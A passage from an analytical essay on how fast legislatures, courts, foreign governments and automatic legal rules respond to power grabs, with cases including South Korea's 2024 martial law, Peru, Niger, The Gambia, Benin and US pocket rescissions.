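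| 10:40 p.m. | The main opposition party calls members to the Assembly | 12 minutes |
| 11:25 p.m. | The army chief becomes martial law commander, and soon issues a decree banning political activity, including the Assembly's | 57 minutes |
| About midnight | More than 200 soldiers land in the grounds by helicopter | About 1½ hours |
| 12:24 or 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building | About 2 hours |
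| 1:01 a.m. | Members vote 190–0 to lift martial law; soldiers soon start leaving | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| 4:27 a.m. | Yoon says he will comply | 5 hours 59 minutes |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet formally lifts martial law | 6 hours 2 minutes |

Reaching a quorum took most of the time before the vote. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demand it, so at least 151 had to get in. Parties other than Yoon's held 192 seats, so they could supply the votes alone only if nearly four in five of their members got past about 1,900 police officers. Some members climbed the fences, and the police kept others out. According to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, the leader of Yoon's party, Han Dong-hoon, also called for the Assembly to annul the decree.

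Soldiers broke in at 12:24 a.m. according to The Korea Times (2024), or at about 12:45 according to Won, so they were inside for roughly 16 to 37 minutes before the vote. Staff blocked the hallways with furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. According to the Constitutional Court's later ruling (*Full English Translation of the Constitutional Court's Ruling on the Impeachment*), Yoon told commanders that there seemed to be no quorum yet and that they should "break down the door and drag them out". The soldiers did not do this. The court credited the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the restraint of soldiers and police. That restraint was probably essential, since armed troops could presumably have forced their way past the furniture.

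The Assembly also needed to vote only once, because it has one chamber, the president cannot veto its demand, and no court has to confirm it. The constitution sets no deadline for complying, and Yoon took almost three and a half hours to announce that he would, but the soldiers had started leaving long before then.

In February 2026 a district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The trial judge found that he meant to paralyze the Assembly "for a considerable period of time" (Daily Sabah's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for insurrection*). Yoon says he only meant to warn the opposition. If that is true, the six hours are weaker evidence of the Assembly's speed, since he would have backed down anyway. But it is hard to see why a president who only wanted to issue a warning would order soldiers to drag legislators out. A verdict on his appeal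 is expected on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

The same Assembly took much longer to impeach Yoon, because impeachment requires the votes of two-thirds of its members. On 7 December most of his party walked out, and the motion failed. The Assembly cannot vote again on a rejected motion in the same session, so members brought a new motion in a new session and passed it on 14 December with 204 votes. This suspended Yoon from office, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, 111 days later.

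### Lima and Tunis

On the morning of 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress, and within hours Congress had removed him. Convening took almost no time because members were already due to vote that day on a week-old motion to remove him, as JURIST's *Peru dispatch* (2022) recounts. Congress then met as planned and removed him for "permanent moral incapacity" by 101 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Daily Sabah's *Peru Congress impeaches Castillo after 'coup' attempt* (2022) had reported the removal by 1:36 p.m. Lima time. Police arrested Castillo, and his vice president, Dina Boluarte, took office the same day.

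Castillo's support collapsed just as quickly. Ministers, diplomats and the head of the army resigned in protest, according to AS/COA's *Primer* (2022). So he might have failed even if Congress had voted a week later, but the vote at least gave officials a new president to obey.

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced that he was dissolving Peru's Congress. The army supported him, and troops shut the building that night. Some members later met elsewhere and swore in a vice president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president, but soldiers and officials kept obeying Fujimori.

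Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament for 30 days late on 25 July 2021. He cited Article 80 of the constitution, although that emergency clause required parliament to remain in session. The speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, tried to enter parliament at 3 a.m., but the army turned him away. Ghana News Agency's *Tensions high in Tunisia after president suspends parliament* describes a video from his party in which a soldier says he has instructions "that parliament is closed". VOV World's *Tunisian democracy in crisis after president ousts government* (2021) reports that huge crowds cheered Saied that night, after a day of protests against the government. In Seoul, by contrast, the crowd outside parliament tried to keep the soldiers out.

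In March 2022, eight months after Tunisian President Kais Saied suspended parliament, a majority of its members met online and voted to end his emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. Meeting online can allow legislators to vote when they are shut out of their building and make a quorum easier to reach, but it does not ensure that soldiers will obey the vote.

A legislature that can act within hours can also be dangerous, because a president who expects to be removed that day has a reason to strike first. The 2022 motion was the third attempt to remove Castillo. Eduardo Gamarra, a political scientist, told the Associated Press that Castillo's move was "technically" not a coup, because Peru's president can dissolve Congress and Congress can remove the president. He thought the side with more power would win (WSVN's *Peru president dissolves Congress, which then ousts him*).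 The Korean court thought that the Assembly's 22 impeachment motions against officials had raised concerns about abuse, but ruled that they did not justify martial law.

### The end of the legislative veto

Congress once had a procedure similar to the Korean one. From 1932, it attached legislative vetoes to many of the powers it gave presidents. Fisher, in *The Legislative Veto*, describes a bargain in which Congress delegated a power on condition that it could control how the executive used it without passing another law. Depending on the statute, both houses, one house or even a committee could block a decision. Under the National Emergencies Act, both houses could end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. Each house had to vote after three days of debate, so senators could not block the resolution with a filibuster, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the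 Legislative Veto* (2026).

The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him remain in the United States. The House of Representatives, acting alone, then voted to have him deported. The Court held that such a measure changes people's legal rights, so both houses must pass it and the president must have a chance to veto it.

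The ruling also covered the vetoes that let Congress take back emergency and war powers. To overturn a presidential act, Congress now has to pass a law, and it usually needs two-thirds of both houses to override the president's veto. A president can therefore keep a policy with the support of just 34 of the 100 senators. Just Security points out that Congress had faced the same problem over Vietnam, when stopping a war took more votes than authorizing one. In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress let a simple majority of both houses end a war, but most lawyers think that provision did not survive *Chadha*. (The law's time limit on unauthorized wars needs no vote and is a separate safeguard.)

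Fisher argues that the legislative veto survived informally, because agencies often still agree to consult committees before acting. These agreements work only while an agency wants to stay on good terms with Congress, so they offer little protection against a president who doesn't want to maintain that relationship.

### Running out the fiscal year

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Richard Nixon repeatedly refused to spend money it had approved. Under the act, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds can freeze them for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money, so delay by Congress normally works against the president.

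On 28 August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September. This was a pocket rescission, a request made so late that the money expires before Congress's review ends. *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), from Congress's Government Accountability Office, calculated that the review would run until 23 October. The money would therefore expire unless both houses passed a law within 33 days, probably with enough votes to override a veto.

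GAO says this is unlawful, because the act requires the president to make the money available unless Congress cancels it, and nobody can spend it after it expires. The White House budget office replies that the act forbids deferrals, another kind of freeze, from running past the end of the fiscal year, but sets no such limit on requests to cancel funds. That is a fair point about the wording, but this reading would let a president cancel whatever was still unspent near the end of every fiscal year. That would be an odd power for the act to grant, since Congress passed it to stop presidents from refusing to spend.

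The courts did not settle the question in time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), Trump sent his request within hours of an appeals court ruling that aid groups could not sue to enforce the act. The court held that Congress had left such suits to the head of GAO, who must first wait 25 days, which would have used up most of the 33 days. On 3 September a judge ordered the government to commit the money under a different law, but six days later Chief Justice Roberts suspended the order for the funds in Trump's request. The full Supreme Court then let the government keep the money frozen. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) explains that the Court found the groups probably could not sue and did not decide whether pocket rescissions are lawful.

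On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump again asked Congress to cancel funding, this time $810 million, mostly for domestic programs. Nine days earlier, the House had announced that it would be away until November. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move a "usurpation" in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1 billion* (2026). Two Democratic senators sought unanimous consent for a bill that would nullify the request and ban any made within 90 days of the money's expiry. A single objection can block a bill under that procedure, and Republican senator Ron Johnson objected, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

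### The Senate and Venezuela

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 without authorization from Congress. The Senate had rejected two attempts in 2025 to restrict military action against Venezuela (TRT World). On 8 January it voted to take up a resolution that would require Congress to approve any further use of force there. *The Senate Moves to Limit Trump on Venezuela* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that five Republicans joined the Democrats.

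Six days later, the war powers resolution lost its Senate majority when two of the five Republicans who had defected changed their votes. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Prevails in Halting Venezuela War Powers Measure in Senate* (2026) describes "fiery phone calls" from Trump to the defectors. Vice President JD Vance broke the resulting tie on a procedural motion that ended debate on the resolution. The House rejected a similar measure in a 215–215 tie on 22 January, 19 days after the capture.

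The administration argued that no American troops remained on the ground in Venezuela. This resembles an argument that a lawsuit is moot, because it implies that Congress had no operation left to stop. But the resolution was about future operations, and a president who has just carried out a successful raid may well want another. Todd Young, one of the two senators who switched, said officials had assured him that no troops remained and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio would testify before a Senate committee. He also told reporters that the vote was "all a communications exercise" (NOTUS's *Republicans Kill Venezuela War Powers Resolution Before Final Vote* (2026)).

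### Procedure or party loyalty?

Schmidt and Metzger call Congress "almost totally unwilling or impotent" to constrain Trump. They attribute the unwillingness to his party's control of both houses, and the impotence to his veto, which would make it hard for members to stop him even if they wanted to.

Vote thresholds and party loyalty are hard to separate, because the threshold determines how many members of the president's party have to vote against him.

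| Vote | Votes needed | Seats outside the president's party | Defectors needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting martial law, South Korea | 151 of 300 | 192 | 0 | Passed in about 2½ hours |
| Impeaching Yoon | 200 of 300 | 192 | 8 | Failed once, then passed after 11 days |
| Passing the Venezuela resolution in the Senate | 51 of 100 | 47 | 4 | Five defected at first, then only three |
| Overriding a veto of it in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 47 | 20 | Never reached this stage |

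Loyalty to Yoon delayed the second Korean vote by a week but could not delay the first, which his opponents could win without anyone from his party. In Washington, party loyalty was enough to decide the Venezuela votes. The resolution did not get a simple majority in either house, so it would also have failed under the pre-*Chadha* rules.

But senators might have voted differently if a simple majority could have bound the president. Suppose a Republican senator would gain 10 from restricting further attacks and lose 3 from Trump's anger. If her vote had a 40% chance of deciding the outcome, defecting would be worth $0.4 \times 10 - 3 = 1$ to her on average. If a veto were certain, she would lose 3 and gain nothing. Young's remark suggests that some senators thought this way, though some of the five who defected on 8 January may have done so because a vote that could not take effect was an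 easy way to look independent.

Many Republicans may have agreed with Trump. In July 2025 Congress approved about $9 billion in cuts that he had requested well before the end of the fiscal year. Some members who let the next $4.9 billion expire probably thought it was wasteful. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) describes the programs Trump cut in 2026 the same way, but objects to his canceling them on his own and mostly blames Congress. Legislators have discussed pocket rescissions for decades without amending the 1974 act. Both parties have controlled Congress during those decades, so loyalty to one president cannot explain the whole delay.

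The legislative calendar also depends on both procedure and loyalty. The House was away in September 2026 because its leaders had sent members home, and the leaders could have called them back. By contrast, legislators in Seoul climbed fences to get to a vote. A bill to ban late requests would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, but senators have discussed putting a ban into a spending bill, which he would find harder to veto. The government's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

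## How fast foreign governments and regional organizations respond

Foreign governments can still act against a power grab after soldiers have closed the parliament and dismissed the judges, because the plotters cannot arrest them. But foreign governments often know less than people inside the country, and unless they send troops, they can only put pressure on whoever has taken power. They can issue a statement within hours. An international organization can suspend a member within days, which takes away its seat and vote. Sanctions, which cut off money and trade, can start just as quickly if neighboring countries agree.

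| Case | Response | Time from the act | Did the elected president hold office afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1991 | American-led troops | About 3 years | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 1997 | West African troops | About 10 months | Yes |
| Honduras, 2009 | Suspension | 6 days | No |
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | West African troops | 41 days | Yes |
| Niger, 2023 | Sanctions | 4 days | No |
| Benin, 2025 | Nigerian jets and troops | Same day | Yes |

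Force worked in all four cases where governments used it, but they seldom use it, and they probably choose cases they expect to win.

### What the datasets count

Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015), in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, counted the signals that states and international organizations sent in response to coups between 1950 and 2011. Coups against democracies and coups in wealthy countries drew the most attention. Oil producers and heavy traders did not necessarily receive more signals, so the study concludes that principles matter more than material interests. A count of signals doesn't show how soon they came or whether they had any effect.

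Suspensions follow a different pattern. In *Credible Commitments? Explaining IGO Suspensions to Sanction Political Backsliding*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2019) attribute intergovernmental organizations' decisions to suspend some members that abandon democratic commitments, but not others, to a combination of geopolitics and the organizations' own rules. This is compatible with Shannon's result if governments condemn on principle when they risk little by doing so, and consider their interests when a response might drive away a useful partner.

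When an organization requires more votes to suspend a member, a smaller group of friendly governments can block the suspension. Suppose 30 members vote, each with an independent 5% chance of objecting. A suspension that requires unanimity passes with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%, while one that requires two-thirds of the members is almost certain to pass.

In later work, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that suspension damages a country's reputation, especially if the country is economically weak or the organization's members are mostly democracies. But suspension alone had no effect on the country's level of democracy or how soon it held its next election. Organizations may mostly suspend the governments that are hardest to influence, which could hide a small effect.

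Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, find that foreign reactions influence how long coup leaders stay in power. They find tentative evidence that reactions from other states mattered most during the Cold War, and that those from international organizations have mattered most since. But even if a junta falls sooner, the government it overthrew may not return. According to *From military putsch to civilian government*, from the research institute IDOS, the standard first demand is that the plotters hand power to a civilian government, and a newly elected president would satisfy that demand.

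Foreign responses may be better at deterring coups than at reversing them. *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) finds that African coups declined meaningfully as the African Union (AU) took a stand against them, even in countries where it seemed to lack leverage. A plotter who would gain 10 from success and lose 10 from failure needs a 50% chance of success to break even. If sanctions would cut his gain to 6, he needs a chance of $10/(6+10)$, or 62.5%. Sanctions could therefore prevent some attempts even if they never remove anyone who has taken power.

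The threat of suspension and sanctions seems to deter coups less than it once did. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Postcard From Cotonou* (2025) counts eleven successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020, eight of them in West Africa. Plotters can see that other juntas have survived both penalties.

### Honduras, 2009

Soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras on 28 June 2009 and sent him into exile. The Organization of American States (OAS) quickly condemned the coup, and its Permanent Council called a special session of all members for 30 June. On 1 July the OAS (2009) gave its diplomats 72 hours to get Zelaya reinstated, after which it would suspend Honduras. *OAS suspends Honduras over coup against Zelaya* (Mail & Guardian, 2009) reports that members voted 33 to 0 for suspension late on 4 July. The suspension took effect immediately.

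Six days is quick for a body of more than 30 governments, and the ultimatum took up half of that time. But the suspension did not require soldiers or clerks in Honduras to act differently. The interim government held out, and Zelaya never returned to office. The two sides signed an accord only on 30 October, according to a case document published by CEJIL, a human rights organization.

Zelaya's term was due to end in early 2010, so the interim government needed to last only about seven months. Honduras held elections in November 2009, and over the next two years most foreign governments recognized the winner, Porfirio Lobo. The election let them accept the outcome without approving of the coup.

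### Niger, 2023

Four days after soldiers detained President Bazoum of Niger on 26 July 2023, the leaders of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) met in Abuja, the Nigerian capital. In their *Final Communique* (2023), they closed the borders with Niger, stopped trade and financial transactions, froze the state's assets and cut off utility services. They demanded that the junta reinstate Bazoum within a week and said that the measures to follow "may include the use of force".

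Sanctions as severe as those ECOWAS imposed on Niger usually take longer. Western governments took 18 days to name their first sanctions targets over Crimea, and the United States took 76 days just to call the events in Niger a coup. ECOWAS quickly detected the coup, called it one and decided how to respond. It could enforce the border closures almost at once, but it did not carry out its threat to use force.

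The threat was not very believable. The day after the summit, DW's *ECOWAS threatens 'use of force' against Niger junta* (2023) quoted Ulf Laessing, a regional analyst at a German foundation, who did not think force was realistic. Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, sided with the junta. The deadline passed on 6 August without action. At a second summit on 10 August, ECOWAS put its regional force on standby, but Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, who chaired the bloc, admitted the ultimatum had failed and called for talks, according to DW's *Niger*.

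A one-week ultimatum adds a week to the reaction lag, which the junta can use to consolidate. But ECOWAS had a reason to wait, because an attack might have got Bazoum killed. It described his detention as a hostage situation. ECOWAS lifted its sanctions on 24 February 2024, almost seven months after imposing them, while Bazoum was still a prisoner. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left the bloc in January 2025.

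### The Gambia, 2016–17

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994, lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He conceded on television the next day but withdrew his concession on 9 December. The Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017) reports that the AU said on 12 December it would take "all necessary measures" to have the result respected, that ECOWAS said much the same five days later, and that several African presidents then tried to persuade Jammeh to leave.

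On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal. The UN Security Council (2017) endorsed the decisions of ECOWAS and the AU to recognize him, and West African troops crossed the border soon afterwards. *ECOWAS Gives Jammeh Ultimatum to Relinquish Power, Leave Gambia* (UNHCR copy) reports that they then stopped to give Jammeh a last chance to leave, and that some 7,000 soldiers were due to take part in the operation. On 21 January he agreed to go, keeping many of his assets.

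Forty-one days was fast enough because Jammeh's lawful term did not end until 19 January. ECOWAS had time to negotiate and assemble an army before then, much as Sri Lanka's Supreme Court had time to rule before the election called when parliament was dissolved. The Gambia was also an easy opponent. Its army had perhaps 1,000 soldiers, about 350 of whom were abroad as peacekeepers. Senegal surrounds the country on land, and its government particularly disliked Jammeh.

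The legal basis for intervening was weaker. The Global Observatory notes that international law gives no general right to invade in support of democracy. A government can invite foreign troops, but Barrow had never governed, and according to the article, there is no known earlier case in which foreign forces installed such a president.

### Benin, 7 December 2025

Mutinous soldiers in Benin attacked the home of a senior general at about 2:10 a.m. on 7 December 2025. A few hours later they attacked the presidential palace, where President Patrice Talon's guards drove them off. They then went to the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed him.

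Benin's government asked neighboring Nigeria for help twice. President Tinubu first sent fighter jets to help dislodge the mutineers from the broadcaster and a military camp, and then sent ground troops, according to his office (Nigeria's State House's *President Tinubu commends Nigeria's armed forces for protecting democracy in Benin Republic* (2025)). Benin's foreign minister later explained that the camp stood among civilian homes, so the aim was to hit the armored vehicles there precisely and keep them from getting out (African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025)). Benin's interior minister had announced at 11:09 a.m. that the army had foiled the coup.

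ECOWAS condemned the coup attempt in Benin the same day and offered support, including its standby force (ECOWAS 2025). At 7:37 p.m. it announced that troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana would deploy at once. ECOWAS's *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025) cites Article 25(e) of its 1999 security protocol, which covers the attempted overthrow of an elected government. But President Talon's side had regained control before ECOWAS announced the deployment, so ECOWAS as an organization mainly helped secure a result that Benin's own soldiers and Nigeria had already achieved.

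Nigeria's contribution is harder to establish. Gulf News reports "decisive airstrikes", while Benin's government credited its loyal troops. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) says those troops regained control with Nigerian air support and French intelligence. The palace guards probably mattered most, because they kept Talon free before any foreign help arrived. The Nigerian strikes may have prevented a longer battle.

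Tinubu should have obtained approval from Nigeria's lawmakers before sending troops abroad, but they gave it only on 9 December, two days after the intervention. Refusing then would have meant recalling soldiers from a successful mission, so Tinubu had presented the legislature with something close to a fait accompli.

### What made quick action possible

Nearby forces and a prior mandate saved time in Benin, but they cannot explain why Nigeria fought there and not in Niger, because Nigeria borders both countries and the 1999 ECOWAS protocol covered both. Cotonou, Benin's largest city, is a short drive from the Nigerian border. The protocol let ECOWAS leaders order a deployment after consulting for a few hours, without first negotiating whether they had the authority.

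The more important difference was that Benin still had a functioning government. Bazoum's representative attended the summit in Abuja, and ECOWAS continued to recognize Bazoum as president, so it could probably have obtained an invitation to intervene. But Bazoum was a captive, and all parts of Niger's security forces were believed to support the junta (Reuben Abati's *Ecowas may resort to 'force' to reinstate Niger's Bazoum* (2023)). An intervention would have meant invading a large country and fighting its army. In Benin, Nigeria could join an army that was already winning, which made success more likely and less expensive.

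Politics also influenced Nigeria's response. In *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, an analysis for the International Crisis Group, Obasi says that divisions at home and in the region had undermined Tinubu's efforts in Niger. In Benin he had a chance to repair his reputation and protect a recent trade agreement. A plotter elsewhere in the region now has to allow for such an intervention, even if he thinks it unlikely. If he has a 60% chance of defeating the loyal troops, and there is a 30% chance that a neighbor will intervene and stop him, his chance of success falls to $0.6 \times 0.7$, or 42%.

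The standby force is less ready than the order of 7 December might suggest. Later that month, ECOWAS leaders (2025) asked their commission to propose ways to make it operational. They also reaffirmed the decisions about Guinea-Bissau that ECOWAS had made on 27 November, the day after soldiers took power there. The quick meeting did not reverse the takeover.

A serious drawback of intervening quickly to protect a sitting president is that he may have been weakening democracy himself. Talon had introduced electoral rules that kept opponents out of the 2021 election and gave his allies most of the seats in parliament. A teacher in Cotonou told African Business that the only viable opposition now seemed to be in the army. Nigeria's intervention stopped soldiers from imposing their own rule, but it also protected the power Talon had gained through those rules.

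A self-coup is difficult for foreign governments to stop because they would normally wait for an invitation from the government, which in this case is the offender. Other leaders may also have done something similar themselves. The Global Observatory points out that few West African presidents were open to the same charge when they criticized The Gambia's Yahya Jammeh, whereas East African leaders said little when Burundi's president sought a third term. The AU's predecessor, the Organization of African Unity, declared in 2000 that an incumbent who refuses to leave after losing a fair election is changing the government unconstitutionally. In The Gambia, the AU also had an elected successor to support, but a president who closes parliament mid-term leaves no such obvious alternative unless the constitution lets legislators name one.

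### A power grab in the strongest state

Nigeria may have come close to needing help itself. *Postcard From Cotonou* describes reports that Nigerian military intelligence uncovered a plot against President Tinubu in September 2025. The army denied the reports, but Tinubu soon replaced much of the military leadership. If plotters took Abuja with the army's support, ECOWAS would lose its main source of jets and troops and might have to face those forces as opponents.

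The mission to The Gambia had about seven soldiers for every one in the Gambian army. Nigeria has well over 100,000 troops, so a mission there would need more than 700,000 to have the same advantage, and its neighbors do not have that many. They could help only if the Nigerian army split and a large part of it stayed loyal.

The United States would be even harder to pressure. No ally could remove an American president by force, and the main international bodies could do little against one. NATO decides by consensus, and its treaty has no procedure for suspending a member. The United States can veto UN Security Council resolutions. It cannot veto its own suspension from the OAS, which takes a two-thirds vote, but Honduras is far weaker and outlasted that penalty. Allies could impose sanctions, withhold intelligence or restrict the use of bases, but many depend on American protection and would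 risk their own security.

Allied governments might have more influence over American officials than over the president. If a dozen of them publicly announced that they would deal only with the lawful authorities, each official would have reason to expect fewer of her colleagues to obey the new ruler, and some who would otherwise have obeyed might stay loyal to the lawful authorities.

After the coup in Niger, ECOWAS promised to recognize only the official acts of President Bazoum and his appointees, and to reject any resignation in his name, but the security forces stayed with the junta. A foreign announcement can probably sway only officials who are already close to refusing to cooperate with a junta.

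Foreign pressure can also backfire if the new ruler portrays those who refuse to cooperate as foreign agents. Obasi reports that stopping a coup in Benin, though a popular cause, exposed Nigeria's President Tinubu to accusations at home of helping France, Benin's former colonial power, regain influence. Allies would be less open to that charge if they had announced their conditions before anyone knew who would break them. They would also save the days otherwise spent negotiating a common position. On 13 January 2017, six days before Gambian President Yahya Jammeh's term ended, the African Union announced the date on which it would stop recognizing him.

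## Safeguards that take effect without a decision

A self-executing safeguard is a rule whose legal effect follows from a date or event, without a fresh decision. The African Union's deadline for Jammeh, for example, took effect without any further meeting. Constitutions and statutes can set such rules decades ahead. Someone still has to recognize a triggering event, but if the trigger is a date, nobody has to detect or name anything or choose a response, so the only lag left is in enforcement.

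### Powers that run out

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposed that a government's emergency powers lapse unless ever larger majorities of the legislature vote to renew them.

| Period | What the government needs to keep its emergency powers |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | Nothing |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
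| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Under this rule, delay hurts the government, because after six or seven months 21 members out of 100 could end an emergency by refusing to renew it. But an American president can keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators.

Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to change behavior before they apply. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers carefully. Legislators who supported the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking weak. But the president also has a reason to hide abuses, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees. He would also lower the threshold for a new emergency only gradually, so that the government could not let one lapse and declare another the next day.

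Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* to the whole idea of a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. A narrower worry is that 21% of a legislature could end emergency powers while the threat was still real, or demand favors for extending them. Ackerman accepts that his design suits occasional terrorist attacks and would not survive years of constant violence.

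South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version. Parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but any later extension requires 60%. A strict limit on one power may lead a government to use another. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency, and a minister extended it month by month for just over two years.

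The effect of an expiry date also depends on who can renew the power. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, which requires only a notice. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

The Roman Republic limited dictators to six months in office and did not allow renewal. According to Ackerman, none of about ninety dictators overstayed in three centuries. But in 82 BC, Sulla marched an army into Rome and became dictator without a time limit.

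### Meetings and terms fixed in advance

Article 16 of the French constitution gives the president sweeping powers when there is a grave and immediate threat to the country or its institutions and the constitutional authorities cannot function properly (Legislationline, *Constitution of the French Republic*, 1958). Parliament then meets as of right, without anyone having to summon it, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while using the powers.

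Charles de Gaulle took emergency powers under Article 16 on 23 April 1961, a day after four retired generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September. Parliament met, as the article required, but in September the Assembly's president refused to let members vote on a motion of censure. The article did not make clear what members could do at these sittings. Under another automatic safeguard, added in 2008, the Constitutional Council must examine after 60 days whether the conditions for emergency powers still hold, even if nobody asks it to.

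Under the Twentieth Amendment to the US Constitution, the terms of the president and vice president "end at noon on the 20th day of January". If the crowd at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 had stopped the count of electoral votes for two weeks, Trump's term would still have ended on time. If no new president or vice president had qualified by then, a 1947 statute would have made the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, acting president. Stopping the count could therefore keep an incumbent in office only if people also ignored the date.

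A fixed date, like other bright lines, also helps people coordinate. On 12 January 2021, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent all American troops a memorandum saying that Joe Biden would become commander in chief on 20 January, so no officer had to judge who had won the election.

### Lawsuits that suspend what they challenge

In Germany, filing a lawsuit is often enough to stop an authority from carrying out a decision while the case is pending. Section 80 of the administrative court code (in English on Legislationline) gives this "suspensive effect" to objections and to suits to annul a decision. In the audit-office example, such a rule would remove the four days that the slower court took to rule. The reaction would then take $2 + 3 + 3 = 8$ days, less than the 10 that the closure takes. Austria has a similar rule. Rajal, Klein and Üblagger (2025), in *Public and Administrative Law 2025*, explain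 that it prevents officials from taking steps that are hard to reverse before anyone has settled the law.

The German rule has large exceptions for taxes, urgent police measures and cases that another statute exempts. For example, according to LawEuro's *Chapter 9. Court proceedings. Asylum Act (Germany)*, a suit against an asylum decision suspends it only in listed cases. An authority can also order the immediate execution of its own decision if it explains the urgency in writing. A court can then restore the suspension and order the authority to undo what it has already done.

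Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced a ban on the company behind *Compact*, a far-right magazine, on 16 July 2024. A lawsuit would normally have suspended the ban automatically, but the ministry prevented this by ordering immediate execution. The company sued on 24 July (JURIST, *German court suspends ban on right-wing Compact Magazine amid ongoing legal proceedings*, 2024), and the Federal Administrative Court suspended the ban, with conditions, on 14 August (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *BVerwG 6 VR 1.24*, 2024). The ministry's order had removed the safeguard for 29 days, a long time for a magazine, but *Compact* survived. The court annulled the ban in June 2025 (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025).

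In France, by contrast, a challenge does not suspend an administrative decision unless a court orders it or a special statute provides for it (Article L4 of the Conseil d'État's *Code of Administrative Justice*, 2014). An urgent procedure in the code can partly make up for this, because it gives a judge 48 hours to rule if officials have seriously and plainly violated a basic freedom.

### Orders that were never valid

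American agencies often have acting heads, because permanent ones need the Senate's approval. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 limits who may serve as acting head and for how long, generally 210 days. If someone serves outside these rules and performs a duty that belongs to the office alone, that action has "no force or effect", and nobody can ratify it later.

In June 2019 the Trump administration made Ken Cuccinelli acting head of the agency that handles asylum claims. He came from outside the agency, so officials created a new post for him and declared its holder the deputy, who could take over automatically. In July the agency issued a directive that cut the time asylum seekers had to get advice before their first interview. On 1 March 2020, Judge Randolph Moss ruled that Cuccinelli's appointment was unlawful and set the directive aside. In theory the directive had been void from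 the start, but asylum officers had applied it for eight months because they had no reason to treat it as void until a court told them to.

### Sanctions that return unless a vote stops them

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council arranged to lift its sanctions on Iran. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore included what diplomats call a snapback. If a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

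Britain, France and Germany reported a breach on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to delay the sanctions' return also got four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognize their return, but the European Union restored its own sanctions two days later.

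The first Trump administration tried to use the same mechanism in August 2020. The United States had left the nuclear agreement two years earlier, and 13 of the other 14 Council members said it was no longer a party and could not trigger a snapback. In September it announced that UN sanctions were back in force, but almost no other government acted on this. The text of the resolution was the same in both years, so the outcome depended on whether other governments accepted the notice as valid.

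### Who recognizes the trigger and who obeys

An automatic rule still needs someone to recognize that its trigger has occurred and someone to act accordingly.

| Safeguard | Who has to recognize the trigger | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's expiring powers | Anyone who can count days and votes | Police and soldiers |
| Parliament meeting under Article 16 | The president, who announces the emergency himself | Guards at parliament |
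| Twentieth Amendment | Anyone with a clock | Soldiers and officials |
| German suspension | The person who sues | The authority that made the decision |
| Vacancies Act | Usually a court | The agency's staff |
| UN snapback | Governments that accept the notice | Banks, ports and customs officers |
| War Powers clock | The president | The president |

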